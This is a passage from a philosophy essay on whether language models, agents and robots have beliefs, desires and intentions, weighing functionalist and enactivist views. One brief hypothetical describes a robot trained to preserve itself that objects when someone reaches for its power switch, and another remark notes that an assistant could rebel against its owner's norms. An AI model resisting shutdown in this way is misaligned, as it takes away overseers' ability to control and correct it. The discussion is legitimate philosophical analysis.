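- It takes part in reasoning of the kind that everyday psychology describes.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- It results from a process of selection.

The probes show that Othello-GPT's activations carry information about the board, and the altered activations show that this information affects its predictions.

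The evidence about reasoning is more mixed. Othello-GPT can predict legal moves even on boards that no real game could produce, so it has learned something general. But Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar, and that following a grammar may not require a model of the world. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computes legal moves before it has computed the whole board. Other researchers think it relies on thousands of narrow rules. Among larger models, GPT-4 classified objects as mops much as people do, giving more weight to an object's shape and use than to its maker's intention. Yet GPT-4o failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle, and models that had learned "A is B" often failed to infer that B is A.

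As evidence of structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked in which direction the 1 lay. After examples that covered only north and east, the model could also answer for south and west, and it could still answer when the researchers rotated the grids. This suggests that its states for the four directions are related to one another as the directions are. But many things can share a structure, so a theory needs more than shared structure to say what the states are about.

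Selection comes from teleosemantics, the theory that a state's content depends on its function. Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals to reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world may be a means of predicting text, in reply to the objection that training selects for prediction, not representation. Their reply fits Othello-GPT well, because legal moves in unfamiliar positions are hard to predict without keeping track of the discs. Applying Ruth Millikan's test means finding what had to be true for the user of a signal to succeed. This gives the same result, since the model's predictions came out right because its states matched the board.

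Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they allow that the models meet some of the conditions only to a degree and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them too. Their case is strong, but representing the world is not enough for having beliefs, because functionalists define a belief partly by how it combines with desires. Othello-GPT, for example, learned to predict any legal move, good or bad, and does not play to win.

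### One number behind sixteen answers

Interpretationists attribute whatever beliefs best predict and rationalize behaviour, so they need to know whether a model's behaviour is coherent enough to predict in this way, but not to look inside the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) reports a test of this.

Language models received 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, a model read a patient's data and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from Werewolf, a game in which players try to discover which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the rest, the model predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

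The researchers put 16 prompts to the model about every case. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of the decisions came with stated stakes, at four levels and in three forms. At one level, for example, the model might learn that

- it should act if the probability is above one third;
- missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm; or
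- acting is a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

These are the same problem for anyone who cares only about the average result. If the probability of disease is z, the bet gains 2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1 points on average, which is positive when z is above one third.

Smolin and Wilder supposed that the model has a single degree of belief, z, in each case, and that all 16 answers depend on it. For a yes-or-no decision they used the formula

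logit P(yes) = α + β logit z,

where logit z is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z). Each prompt has its own α and β, and β has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to act. Suppose that, for some prompt, β is 4 and the model is equally likely to act or not when z is one third. Then α is about 2.77. The model will act about 94 per cent of the time when z is one half, but only about 6 per cent of the time when z is one fifth.

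After estimating these numbers from some of the cases, the researchers made predictions for new ones. They inferred z from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower because their decisions followed the inferred number only weakly. They also tended to require more certainty before acting when the decision was a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

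Letting each case have two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking directly for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. The method also worked in domains and with question types that the researchers had not used to estimate α and β.

Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have shown that the models have beliefs. They accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny it, and that models may form their "beliefs" differently from people. The experiment also covered only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. Their caution seems right, since a single number, the temperature it registers, also predicts everything a thermostat does. But a thermostat does only one thing, whereas a strong model's estimate of who is the werewolf shows up in many different choices. That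 is closer to the unity that Jonathan Bennett required before attributing a desire. The test is weaker evidence of what the models want, because the prompts supplied the stakes.

### Playing Darwin

A chatbot told to play Charles Darwin may say that light travels through an invisible aether, as scientists of his time supposed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined whether such a model treats the claim as true or only says it. They used 15 characters: ten historical figures and five people typical of their period. For each, they collected false statements that the character would have believed.

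The researchers trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. In one behavioural test, they made it appear that the model had asserted a claim, replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and recorded how often the model stood by the claim. In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model reasoned from it.

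A written instruction made the model Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but hardly affected what the probe measured. The table shows the effect of changing the same model's weights instead. Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains a model on a description of the character's outlook and then on the model's descriptions of itself. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, becomes malicious in general.

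| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The comparison with the misaligned model isn't exact, because that model was tested on different claims. Its shift of 0.28, for instance, was for statements that denied atrocities or endorsed the people who committed them. Even so, the first row is good evidence that a model can speak fluently as Darwin without treating Darwin's mistakes as true. It stood by statements that were both true and acceptable in the character's time in 64.9 per cent of cases, so it wasn't just giving way to every objection.

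Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for these measurements and acknowledge that the probe may respond to how plausible or familiar a statement is. The behavioural results give some independent support, since the model was more likely to stand by statements that scored higher on the probe, but the correlation was only 0.21.

### Who believes in the aether

Even if something in the Darwin conversation has beliefs, it isn't obvious what that thing is. One candidate is Beckmann and Butlin's persona. The lightly trained Darwin has a stable manner and identity but no stable disposition to insist on the aether, and it often withdrew the claim while staying in character. If this persona has any beliefs, it still does not really believe in the aether. A character produced by Open Character Training is a better candidate, because it usually stands by such claims and reasons from them.

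In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models", David Chalmers distinguishes merely playing a role from realizing it. Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest that there are degrees between the two, depending on how the model acquired the role. Chalmers also proposes that what we talk to is tied to the thread of a single conversation, and another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments bears on this proposal.

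Researchers had a language model reason five separate times about a case, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. They then asked it for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers about a case, though they shouldn't have mattered if the degree of belief belonged only to the trained weights. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict those that followed another, presumably because the same weights produced them all.

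A functionalist can therefore attribute different beliefs to different bearers. The model is disposed to treat the claim that the earth orbits the sun as true in almost any conversation, so there is little harm in saying that the model believes it. The conclusion that this player is the werewolf guides only one thread, which fits Chalmers's proposal well. The best candidate for the bearer of the office agent's belief about invoice 41 is still the agent together with its stored records.

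### What a language model might want

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have representations but leave open whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full everyday sense. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025), which Smolin and Wilder quote, states the interpretationist condition for beliefs and desires together. Under it, whether ChatGPT wants anything depends on how well we can predict its actions by treating it as rational.

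Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess while another wants to write a poem. The second is that the model may have one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it does not believe. The first reply fits the evidence about reasoning in separate threads. The second is hard to test because almost any answer might please somebody.

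Agents with tools behave much more like creatures with goals. A coding agent may divide a task into parts, write and test programs, and try something else when a test fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the user sets the goal, that such agents usually start each session with no memory of the last, and that training may have given them a mix of tendencies with no settled order of priority. The first point doesn't seem decisive, because Ava can want to finish a task at work even though her employer assigned it. But she also has desires that nobody gave her, and it is hard to name one that the office agent has. The lack of memory matters less for the office agent, which keeps its notes.

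Goldstein has also argued, with Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, that language agents do have desires. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) reconstruct the argument as setting three conditions for a desire: it must have content that could be fulfilled or not, it must have causes and effects, and the generalizations of everyday psychology must be largely true of it. The office agent's goal of keeping bottled water in stock seems to meet all three. Under these conditions, the agent wants the water to arrive, although it does not want to drink it.

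Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They argue directly from what language models do, without first settling a theory of representation. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever hold that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions. The argument is attractive because it starts from something users see every day. In ordinary life, anyone who can answer a question about trains has beliefs about trains. A sceptic will reply that a model only produces sentences that would be answers if a person gave them, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that models answer questions.

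For desire in particular, Cappelen and Dever use a list of typical features and require a system to have enough of them. Someone who wants a thing typically

- acts in ways that she believes will bring it about;
- feels pleasure when it seems to have happened, and displeasure when it doesn't;
- believes that it would be good;
- attends to reasons in its favour; and
- notices information that bears on it.

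Creatures with desires also tend to want what is good, what they need to survive and reproduce, and pleasure rather than pain. Ava's desire for a drink has nearly all the features of desire. The office agent acts to get bottled water, responds to a low stock count, and will give reasons for the order if asked. But it doesn't need water and shows no sign of pleasure when the delivery arrives. David Lewis's "near enough" leaves open whether the agent has enough of the features.

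### Rhymes and plans

In a study that Friedman and Duede discuss, Williams looked inside language models for states that meet Michael Bratman's conditions for an intention. Such a state has a world-to-mind direction of fit and involves commitment. It can concern the future, can be abstract enough that several actions would carry it out, and fits into a larger set of plans.

Some of the evidence on whether language models have intentions comes from rhyming verse. Before Claude writes the second line of a couplet, states connected with a possible rhyming word become active and influence the line. Williams found that such states can be abstract and can relate to text at least ten tokens ahead. They meet the criterion of commitment less well, because a model that has apparently selected "hat" as its last word may still write a line that would also suit "cat". Williams concluded that if these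 states are intentions, they are not quite intentions in the human sense.

Friedman and Duede object that people often leave room for a second plan. Ava may intend to repay her colleague in cash and keep her banking app ready in case she can't find him. This is a fair point about commitment, but the couplet doesn't show whether "cat" is a fallback or a rival that the model hasn't ruled out. To find out, one would have to prevent the model from using "hat" and see what it did.

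Planning a rhyme a few words ahead covers a much shorter span than planning a payment on Friday. Agents manage longer tasks mainly by writing a plan down, carrying out a step and reading the plan again. Goldstein and Levinstein mention coding agents that list steps and then follow them. Such a list could be part of an intention in the way that Otto's notebook could be part of a belief, but only if it controls what the agent does next. The longer an agent keeps finding new means to the same end, the harder it becomes to predict its actions without mentioning that end. For an interpretationist, persistence over a long task is therefore better evidence of an intention than any single plan. A functionalist of Lewis's kind would also ask whether the plan rules out conflicting options, as Ava's intention to repay the money stops her from spending it.

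### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede doubt that anyone can identify beliefs by reading a model's activations. Researchers find only the categories they look for. In the Othello experiments, for example, a simple probe for "black" and "white" did badly, while one for "mine" and "yours" did well. A probe for truth might instead have picked up "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts", which would fit most of the same sentences. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that one supposed truth detector, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not". Later probes have overcome some of these problems, but the doubt about what they measure remains.

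Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. Ava might think it probably won't rain at the seaside but pack as if it will, because an umbrella is light. If the umbrella weighed ten kilograms, she would stop assuming rain, but her opinion of the weather would be the same. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, whereas belief should change with the evidence. They say that telling the two apart requires watching what a system does in many different circumstances.

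Smolin and Wilder's experiment did part of this by varying the stakes from prompt to prompt. For the strongest models, a single number for each case still predicted the decisions well. If the models had only been accepting things for practical purposes, that number should have changed with the stakes. The test would be more convincing if it also varied the evidence and gave the models more realistic tasks.

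Friedman and Duede are right that a state's role includes what it would do in other circumstances. But a functionalist can't rely on behaviour alone, because Block's machine could behave well in every conversation by looking up its replies in a stored list. Changing Othello-GPT's activations showed how it produced its predictions, which watching it play could not have shown. Evidence from behaviour and from a model's inner workings is better combined, and Friedman and Duede accept that studying those workings has some value.

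### The actor behind the part

Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend treating a chatbot as if it were playing a part. Users can then predict its behaviour by talking about its beliefs and desires, as they would with a character in a novel, without assuming that anyone has them. This is sensible advice for interpreting what chatbots say about themselves. In an experiment by Anthropic, a version of its model Claude running a vending machine business said that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so people could not use the statement to predict what it would do.

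Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, considers the stronger view that a language model only plays a part and has no mental states. Shanahan and colleagues don't commit to this view. Shevlin's main objection is that actors have minds of their own. An improvising actor makes a character sound angry because she intends to, and her intention explains why we can predict the character. If nobody is playing the chatbot's part, something else has to explain why we can predict the chatbot.

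One possible explanation is that the model combines patterns from text by people who did have minds. Shevlin thinks this fits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than recent ones, which keep a consistent character while searching the web, taking in new information and working with other agents. The evidence about Darwin also counts somewhat against the stronger view. The lightly trained model said that the aether was real, but in its activations and later behaviour it mostly treated the claim as false. Some internal state tracked the facts separately from the role the model was playing, and a functionalist has some reason to call that state a belief.

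### Shallow and deep concepts

Psychofunctionalists define mental states by the roles that scientific psychology gives them, so they set stricter conditions for belief. Shevlin cites Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who hold that people acquire beliefs automatically, that evidence against a belief makes the person who holds it uncomfortable, and that beliefs grow stronger with time and repetition. A language model is unlikely to meet all these conditions. But Block's Martians might not meet them either, so the theory may be correct about human belief but too narrow for belief in general.

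Shevlin compares this with research on vision. The light-sensitive cells in vertebrates' eyes work differently from those in many insects' eyes. A biologist studying vertebrate vision has to describe the vertebrate kind, while one studying vision across all animals needs a broader description. Similarly, someone who asks what human beliefs have in common with a language model's states may find a useful category that a theory of human belief would leave out.

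Whether a machine can have a mental state depends on which mental concept we mean. Shevlin calls a concept "deep" if it applies only to things that work in a particular way inside, and "shallow" if it is mostly about what something does. Mental imagery is fairly deep. Some people say they have no mental images, yet they can judge whether two rotated shapes match. We say that they do the task without imagery, not that they have a different sort of imagery. Nausea is also deep, because it involves particular bodily processes. Belief, desire and intention are shallower, so they are better candidates for states a machine could have.

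Shevlin concedes that the distinction is partly about words. We say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this tells us nothing about how either moves. He also sets aside whether a language model's states have genuine content and whether it is conscious, so his argument can't satisfy anyone who thinks belief requires either. But the distinction helps with the examples of Ava's thirst and her debt. Shevlin imagines aliens whose biology is so unlike ours that they never feel hunger or thirst. We could hardly make sense of their cities and art without attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them, and they could presumably borrow money and intend to repay it. If thirst is deep and intending to pay is shallow, the office agent's lack of a throat counts against its being thirsty but not against its intending to pay invoice 41 on Friday.

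## Language models and robots judged by embodied and enactive criteria, 2021 to 2026

Enactivists hold that only an agent can intend anything, and that reliably pursuing a goal is not enough to make a system an agent. They therefore would not accept that a system intends to pay an invoice merely because of what it does. Barandiaran and Almendros tested language models against three conditions for agency that a bacterium swimming towards sugar is supposed to meet. They concluded that the models fail individuality and normativity, and partly fail interactional asymmetry.

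### A chatbot and the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model lacks individuality because it neither produces nor sustains itself. Engineers build it, other people keep its computers running, and nothing it writes contributes to its upkeep. Producing answers does not change its weights. They also find it hard to say what the individual would be, since the weights are a fixed set of operations, the text that passes through them is different each time, and the hardware works the same way whatever program it runs.

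A model fails the normativity condition because its standards of success come from the error measure that engineers chose for its training, and it does not deteriorate if its answers are bad. Barandiaran and Almendros support this verdict by observing that chatbots often repeat a failed answer and find the mistake only when somebody asks them to look for it. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, reach the same verdict by comparing chatbots with friends. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired or worried, or may tactfully try to present the problem differently, whereas a chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely. People do find chatbots frustrating, but not because the conversation conflicts with anything the chatbot needs.

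The asymmetry condition requires a system to be the source of what it does. If a nurse does exactly what a patient needs, the action is still the nurse's, not the patient's. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a chatbot partly fails this condition. It does nothing until a prompt arrives, and they compare its operation from then on to rolling downhill. The failure is only partial because each token the chatbot produces becomes part of its input, so it also reshapes the slope as it goes.

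Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a functionalist who treats thinking as computation can count language models as agents. A model can infer from a forecast of rain that someone should take an umbrella, and on this view it matters little that the model has no hand to pick one up. They object that this account of agency is too broad, because it does not distinguish actions from mere events. Someone who reaches for a bicycle is acting, while someone whom the wind pushes towards it is not. However, a functionalist can draw the same distinction by saying that a desire for the bicycle causes the reaching but not the pushing. The two sides still disagree about whether a system that fails the first two conditions can have a desire at all.

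### Whether better planning changes the verdicts

Barandiaran and Almendros, writing between 2023 and 2025, described language models as poor planners. They suggested that the models have trouble taking future words into account, and that mistakes build up when no person corrects them. They imagined an agent baking a cake and ending up with a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. The arithmetic supports their worry, since an agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and never corrects a mistake, has only about an even chance of completing 34 steps without one.

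These remarks are now out of date. States linked to a rhyming word can become active in a model well before it writes the word, and agents now correct many of their own mistakes.

The verdict on individuality does not depend on planning, because a model that could plan a year ahead would still not build or maintain itself. The verdict on normativity loses some of its support, because models that reason at length now often detect an error and start again unprompted. But its main basis, that the standards of success come from outside the model, is unaffected.

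Only the verdict on asymmetry depends much on performance. An agent that breaks a task into parts, checks the results and changes its approach controls more of its interaction with its surroundings than a chatbot that answers one question. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such additions make a model more of a source of its behaviour, but hold that they cannot make it a genuine agent while it lacks individuality and norms of its own. Their conclusion is therefore hard to overturn with a better model, and success or failure at tasks was never good evidence for it.

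### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton" rather than an agent. An automaton carries out operations without supervision but cannot define its own identity or norms. The model is an interlocutor because it takes part in conversations and because it stands between its users and a huge body of human writing. They also describe it as a library that talks. GPT-3 learned from about 200 billion words, or roughly two million books. A person reading eight hours a day at 200 words a minute would need about 5,700 years to read them.

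People wrote the texts in the library for purposes, such as getting an answer or explaining how to cook a meal, and those purposes gave the texts their structure. A model trained on them produces text with the same structure, and fine-tuning keeps its output within limits that people find acceptable. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore call models "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bounded", but deny that they are purposeful. Suppose the office agent writes that it will try another supplier because the first has run out. The sentence reads like a statement of purpose because people who had purposes wrote similar sentences.

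Cuffari and colleagues explain a chatbot user's sense of talking to someone by what the user contributes. People often rehearse conversations with an absent friend and fill in the friend's replies. With a chatbot, the replies appear on a screen, but the user still imagines the person behind them. Cuffari and colleagues mention that people who wear automated insulin pumps, which don't resemble a person or an animal, sometimes speak on the pump's behalf. The feeling of talking to someone is therefore poor evidence that anyone is there.

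This account explains chatbots better than it explains agents. An agent can count the bottles in a storeroom, order more, and switch suppliers when an order fails, which a library cannot do. Barandiaran and Almendros say that people can also command a talking library, and that it can partly judge whether a result matches the goal it was given. That ability is a large part of what functionalists mean by having a goal. Barandiaran and Almendros also compare a language model that keeps external notes with Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The comparison shows how notes could restore agency to someone who has lost it. But Leonard wanted revenge before he wrote anything down, so the comparison leaves open whether notes could give agency to something that never had it.

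### Language as an activity

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, object to the idea that a language model has learned language. In their view the idea depends on two false assumptions. One is that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture, and the other is that data can contain all of it. They regard language as something people do, with three features that models lack:

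- It is embodied, since people speak with tone, gesture and timing as well as words.
- It is participatory, since speakers respond to one another and work out together what is going on.
- It is precarious, since a conversation can go wrong and the people in it have something to lose.

One of their examples is "algospeak", the substitute words people use online to keep their posts from being removed, such as "unalive" for "kill". When moderators catch on to a word, the community invents another. These users risk losing their accounts or their audience. A model can learn "unalive" from their posts, but it doesn't need the word to avoid being silenced.

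Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and learning, replied that he didn't know anyone who thought language models were complete in either sense. This seems a fair complaint about the first part of the argument. The part about embodiment, participation and precariousness doesn't depend on anyone believing that they are complete, and it describes real differences between Ava's conversations and a chatbot's.

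But those differences are about language, and it is not clear what they show about belief. Birhane and McGann conclude that models are not linguistic agents in the way humans are. Dogs aren't either, and most people think a dog can believe its dinner is in the bowl. An enactivist could answer that a dog has other claims to a mind, such as a living body that needs dinner, whereas a language model has only its sentences. That answer would be strong if fluent sentences were the only evidence, but researchers have also changed what models treat as true by altering their internal states, and Othello-GPT, whose states tracked a board, never produced a sentence of any human language. Birhane and McGann's argument is therefore a reason not to credit the office agent with everything involved in Ava's promise to her colleague, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks a belief about invoice 41.

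### What writers leave behind

During the Covid pandemic, researchers asked people whether they had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. Given the same question, GPT-3 answered that it felt more anxious than usual and had intrusive thoughts about the virus. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs cite this answer and ask how a system that had never lived through anything could describe the experience so convincingly.

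They think earlier critics of AI, including Dreyfus, made this hard to explain by assuming that only something that understands could use language well. Dreyfus had argued that a machine with millions of stored facts would not know which were relevant. For practical purposes, models now often seem to know. Anyone who keeps Dreyfus's assumption must conclude that the models understand.

Durt and colleagues reject the assumption. When Ava speaks, she begins with a rough sense of what she means, and familiar phrases come to her and limit how the sentence can go on, so she seldom chooses each word separately. Durt and colleagues compare this to making a collage. Over many generations, speakers' experiences shape these patterns of language, which then influence what later speakers say. A model learns the statistical regularities in these patterns and recombines them, and readers fill in what is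 missing. On this account, GPT-3 could describe pandemic anxiety because anxious people tend to write in similar ways.

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models*, Durt distinguishes a word's co-text, the words around it, from its context, the wider situation in which people use it. Language models compute only co-text, but this can make up for much of the missing context because people in shared situations produced the text. Someone who has never heard of a shehnai can learn from a dictionary that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Durt argues that this works because the reader already understands some of the other words from living among things and people.

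This is a plausible explanation of where a model's abilities come from, but it does not show that the model has no beliefs. Othello-GPT also learned only from traces of games, yet it came to track the board. A language model could likewise draw on patterns in human writing *by* forming states that represent what the writing is about. Durt's distinction also applies less well to an agent with tools. When the office agent reads that six bottles are left, it reads that number because six bottles are in the storeroom, and the number would have been different if somebody had taken one.

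### Froese's dilemma

Tom Froese, who helped set out the requirements for enactive AI in 2009, co-wrote the paper on patterns of language use, which was titled *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* in an earlier version. He later changed his mind and explained why in *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, a reply to the 2024 book *The Blind Spot*. In that book, the physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson held that no AI system comes close to recognizing what is relevant.

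The problem Froese raises can be put as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Competence with language of the kind that language models display requires sense-making.
2. Sense-making requires a living body.
3. Language models have this competence and do not have living bodies.

Embodied and enactive theorists had long accepted that making sense of things requires a living body, and that using language competently requires making sense of things. Together these claims imply that no machine without a living body could talk sensibly about everyday matters. For decades machines did fail at this, and Froese thinks that Frank, Thompson and Gleiser's position draws much of its force from those failures. But it now looks hard to deny that language models use language competently. So either they make sense of things without living bodies, or competent language use does not require making sense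 of things.

Froese chooses the first alternative and proposes that we recognize language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a distinctive embodiment provided by technology. Enactivists could then investigate which aspects of sense-making are universal and which are found only in organisms.

His objection to the second alternative concerns human beings. Frank wrote on the website Big Think that experience is the precondition for everything else, and his book with Thompson and Gleiser claims that human thinking is intertwined with lived experience. If a machine can talk about relevance, jokes and illness without any sense-making, it is harder to say what sense-making contributes when a person talks about them. Perhaps Ava's sentences also come from learned patterns, and her experience merely accompanies them.

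An enactivist who takes the second alternative can still defend part of the theory. Two systems may do the same thing in different ways, as birds and aeroplanes both fly but only birds flap their wings. Experience could likewise be essential to how people talk, even if other systems can talk without it. Froese's earlier paper suggests another reply, that competent language requires sense-making *somewhere*. On this revision of the first claim, people did the sense-making, and the model works with what they produced. This reply seems good enough to save the claim about human beings.

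An enactivist who accepts this position, however, can no longer argue that machines will fail at some task because they have no body. That was Dreyfus's argument, and the only one that experience could test. She also can't treat a person's sensible conversation as enough by itself to show that the person is making sense of things. She has to rely on what she knows about the person's body and life, and to explain what would go wrong in a speaker who said all the same things without sense-making.

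Froese's own choice also creates a problem for enactivism. Language models don't seem to treat anything as good or bad for their own continuation, and they lack the constitutive autonomy that he and Ziemke required of a sense-maker in 2009. If they make sense of things anyway, the definition of sense-making has to change. Defining it as sensitivity to what is relevant would let language models in, but it would also turn sense-making into something most functionalists already believe in. Either answer to the dilemma is therefore a problem for enactivists, but not for functionalists, who never accepted the second claim.

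### Adding notes, a timer and a body

Giving language models bodies may not remove the dilemma. Engineers extend the models in stages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the program around the model in a language agent. The office agent's harness includes its notes, its tools and a timer that starts it every hour.

Robots can use a language model in two main ways. One way is to connect it to existing software for controlling robots, as Mower, Wan and colleagues (2026) do in *A robot operating system framework for using large language models*. The other is to use a vision-language-action model, which handles most of the process in a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described one such model, π0.5. It controlled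 a two-armed robot on a wheeled base, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data. When instructed to clean a kitchen, the model first produces a smaller step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then the arm movements for about the next second. It then takes in new camera images and continues.

Suppose such a robot fetches Ava's drink. It opens the fridge, finds the milk in the way, moves it and takes out the bottle. The robot has a better claim to *individuality* than a chatbot in one respect, because its physical boundary is obvious. Its left arm is clearly part of the system, while people might have to decide whether the office agent's payment service is part of that agent. But the robot does not make or repair its arm, and its boundary stays in place when the power is off.

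Enactivists also recognize a second kind of individual, which consists of habits that keep one another going. π0.5 also falls short here, because its weights stay fixed while it works, so repeatedly fetching a bottle does not make it more inclined to look in that fridge. In November 2025 the same company described a successor, π*0.6, that had learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections, so a robot's past activity can shape how it acts later. The office agent comes closer in another way. If it notes that it should check Baker's account number twice, follows the note and copies it into each month's instructions, the routine helps to sustain itself. Ava's habit would fade if she stopped acting on it, whereas a file stays on a disk even if nobody follows it, though engineers could make unused notes expire. Present designs therefore fail this version of the condition, but machines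 in general need not.

*Normativity* changes least. If the robot drops the bottle, it has failed at what Ava asked it to do, but the robot is no worse off unless the broken glass damages its wheels.

A body makes the most difference to *interactional asymmetry*. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a model that can process pictures still doesn't look around, because nothing it does changes what it sees next. The robot's movements do change what its cameras see, and it uses the new images to choose its next movement. The robot would probably satisfy much of O'Regan and Noë's account of perception, although π0.5 learned how images change with movement partly from recordings of robots that people steered by remote control. The review *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025) lists operating in real time, connecting words with things and recovering when something goes wrong among the open problems.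 But these are matters of degree, and a person with poor eyesight and slow reactions is still the source of her actions.

Ava goes to the fridge because she is thirsty, and the robot acts because somebody gives it an instruction, which a timer or a low stock count could replace. Needing a trigger therefore does not distinguish the robot from Ava. Barandiaran and Almendros would answer that her thirst belongs to a body with needs, whereas a clerk set the timer. On their account, behaviour counts as action only if the system regulates it by its own norms. The third condition thus depends on the second, and a robot that met every practical test of independence would still fail the third condition.

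### A trained wish to keep going

An engineer might try to supply the missing norms by training a robot to preserve itself. It might learn to return to its charging point when its battery falls below 20 per cent, keep away from stairs, and object if somebody reaches for its power switch. Would it then be precarious?

Whether a system is precarious depends on what happens to it if it does nothing, so training can give it the goal of keeping itself running without making it precarious. Suppose two robots have had the same training, and both drive to the charging point when their batteries fall to 20 per cent. The first stores everything it has learned on an ordinary disk, while the second stores what it has learned since leaving the factory in a memory that is permanently erased when the power runs out. If both get stuck behind a door and run out of power, the first stops until somebody plugs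 it in, but the second loses everything that made it different from other robots of its model.

The self-preservation goal therefore does not count as precariousness in the first robot. The second robot is precarious because of its memory, and would be so without the goal. The goal supplies adaptivity, which Di Paolo also required, because the robot responds to a dangerous tendency before it is too late.

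Ava did not choose to need water or to feel thirsty, and being shaped by natural selection hardly disqualifies her. An enactivist therefore needs a stronger objection than that somebody else chose both the memory and the goal. One is that the second robot preserves a pattern that it doesn't produce, using chips and motors that others have to make. Enactivists differ on whether this matters. Barandiaran and Almendros's first condition is that a system produce itself "or at least" sustain itself, and they allow that there may be a digital form of agency that nobody has yet discovered. Jaeger (2023), who also starts from the theory of self-production, thinks true agency is extremely unlikely to emerge in artificial systems.

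This pair of robots shows clearly how enactivists and functionalists disagree. The robots have the same sensors, program and movements, so a functionalist will say that both want to recharge or that neither does. An enactivist who accepts the second robot as precarious has to say that only the second has anything at stake, because of a kind of memory chip that makes no difference to its behaviour until it fails. That seems odd as an explanation of the robots' movements, but less odd as an account of what is good or bad for them, since the second robot does have more to lose. Even then, the second robot needs electricity, and it would still not want the drink it fetches for Ava.

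Few companies are likely to build the second robot on purpose. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that not having norms of its own may be a useful safety feature in an assistant, because one that could set its own could also rebel against its owner's norms.

### The person and the model together

If a machine can't properly have intentions on its own, perhaps a person and a machine can have them together. Suppose the office manager begins an e-mail to Baker with "We have received your invoice and", and a language model completes the sentence with "will pay it on Friday". She had no day in mind, but Friday looks right, so she accepts the words and sends the e-mail. Where did the intention to pay on Friday come from?

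When a manager writes a message with a language model, Barandiaran and Almendros say, the intention behind it comes from somewhere between the two. When people write with a pen, the act of writing often draws out ideas they did not have beforehand, and a second, more detached process checks whether the words match what they meant. Both processes centre on the writer, because the paper contributes nothing of its own. A model that has read the manager's earlier messages suggests text that fits her style and the situation, and she adopts some of it as her own. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, because it lies between an intention formed inside a person and one that she extends into a passive tool such as Otto's notebook.

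This describes a common experience well, but the source of an intention need not share it. If the manager's sister had suggested paying on Friday, the manager would now intend to do so, and nobody would say that the two sisters had to share the intention. The same goes for a model's suggestion. Once the manager accepts it, she is the one who keeps the money available and would feel awkward if the payment were late.

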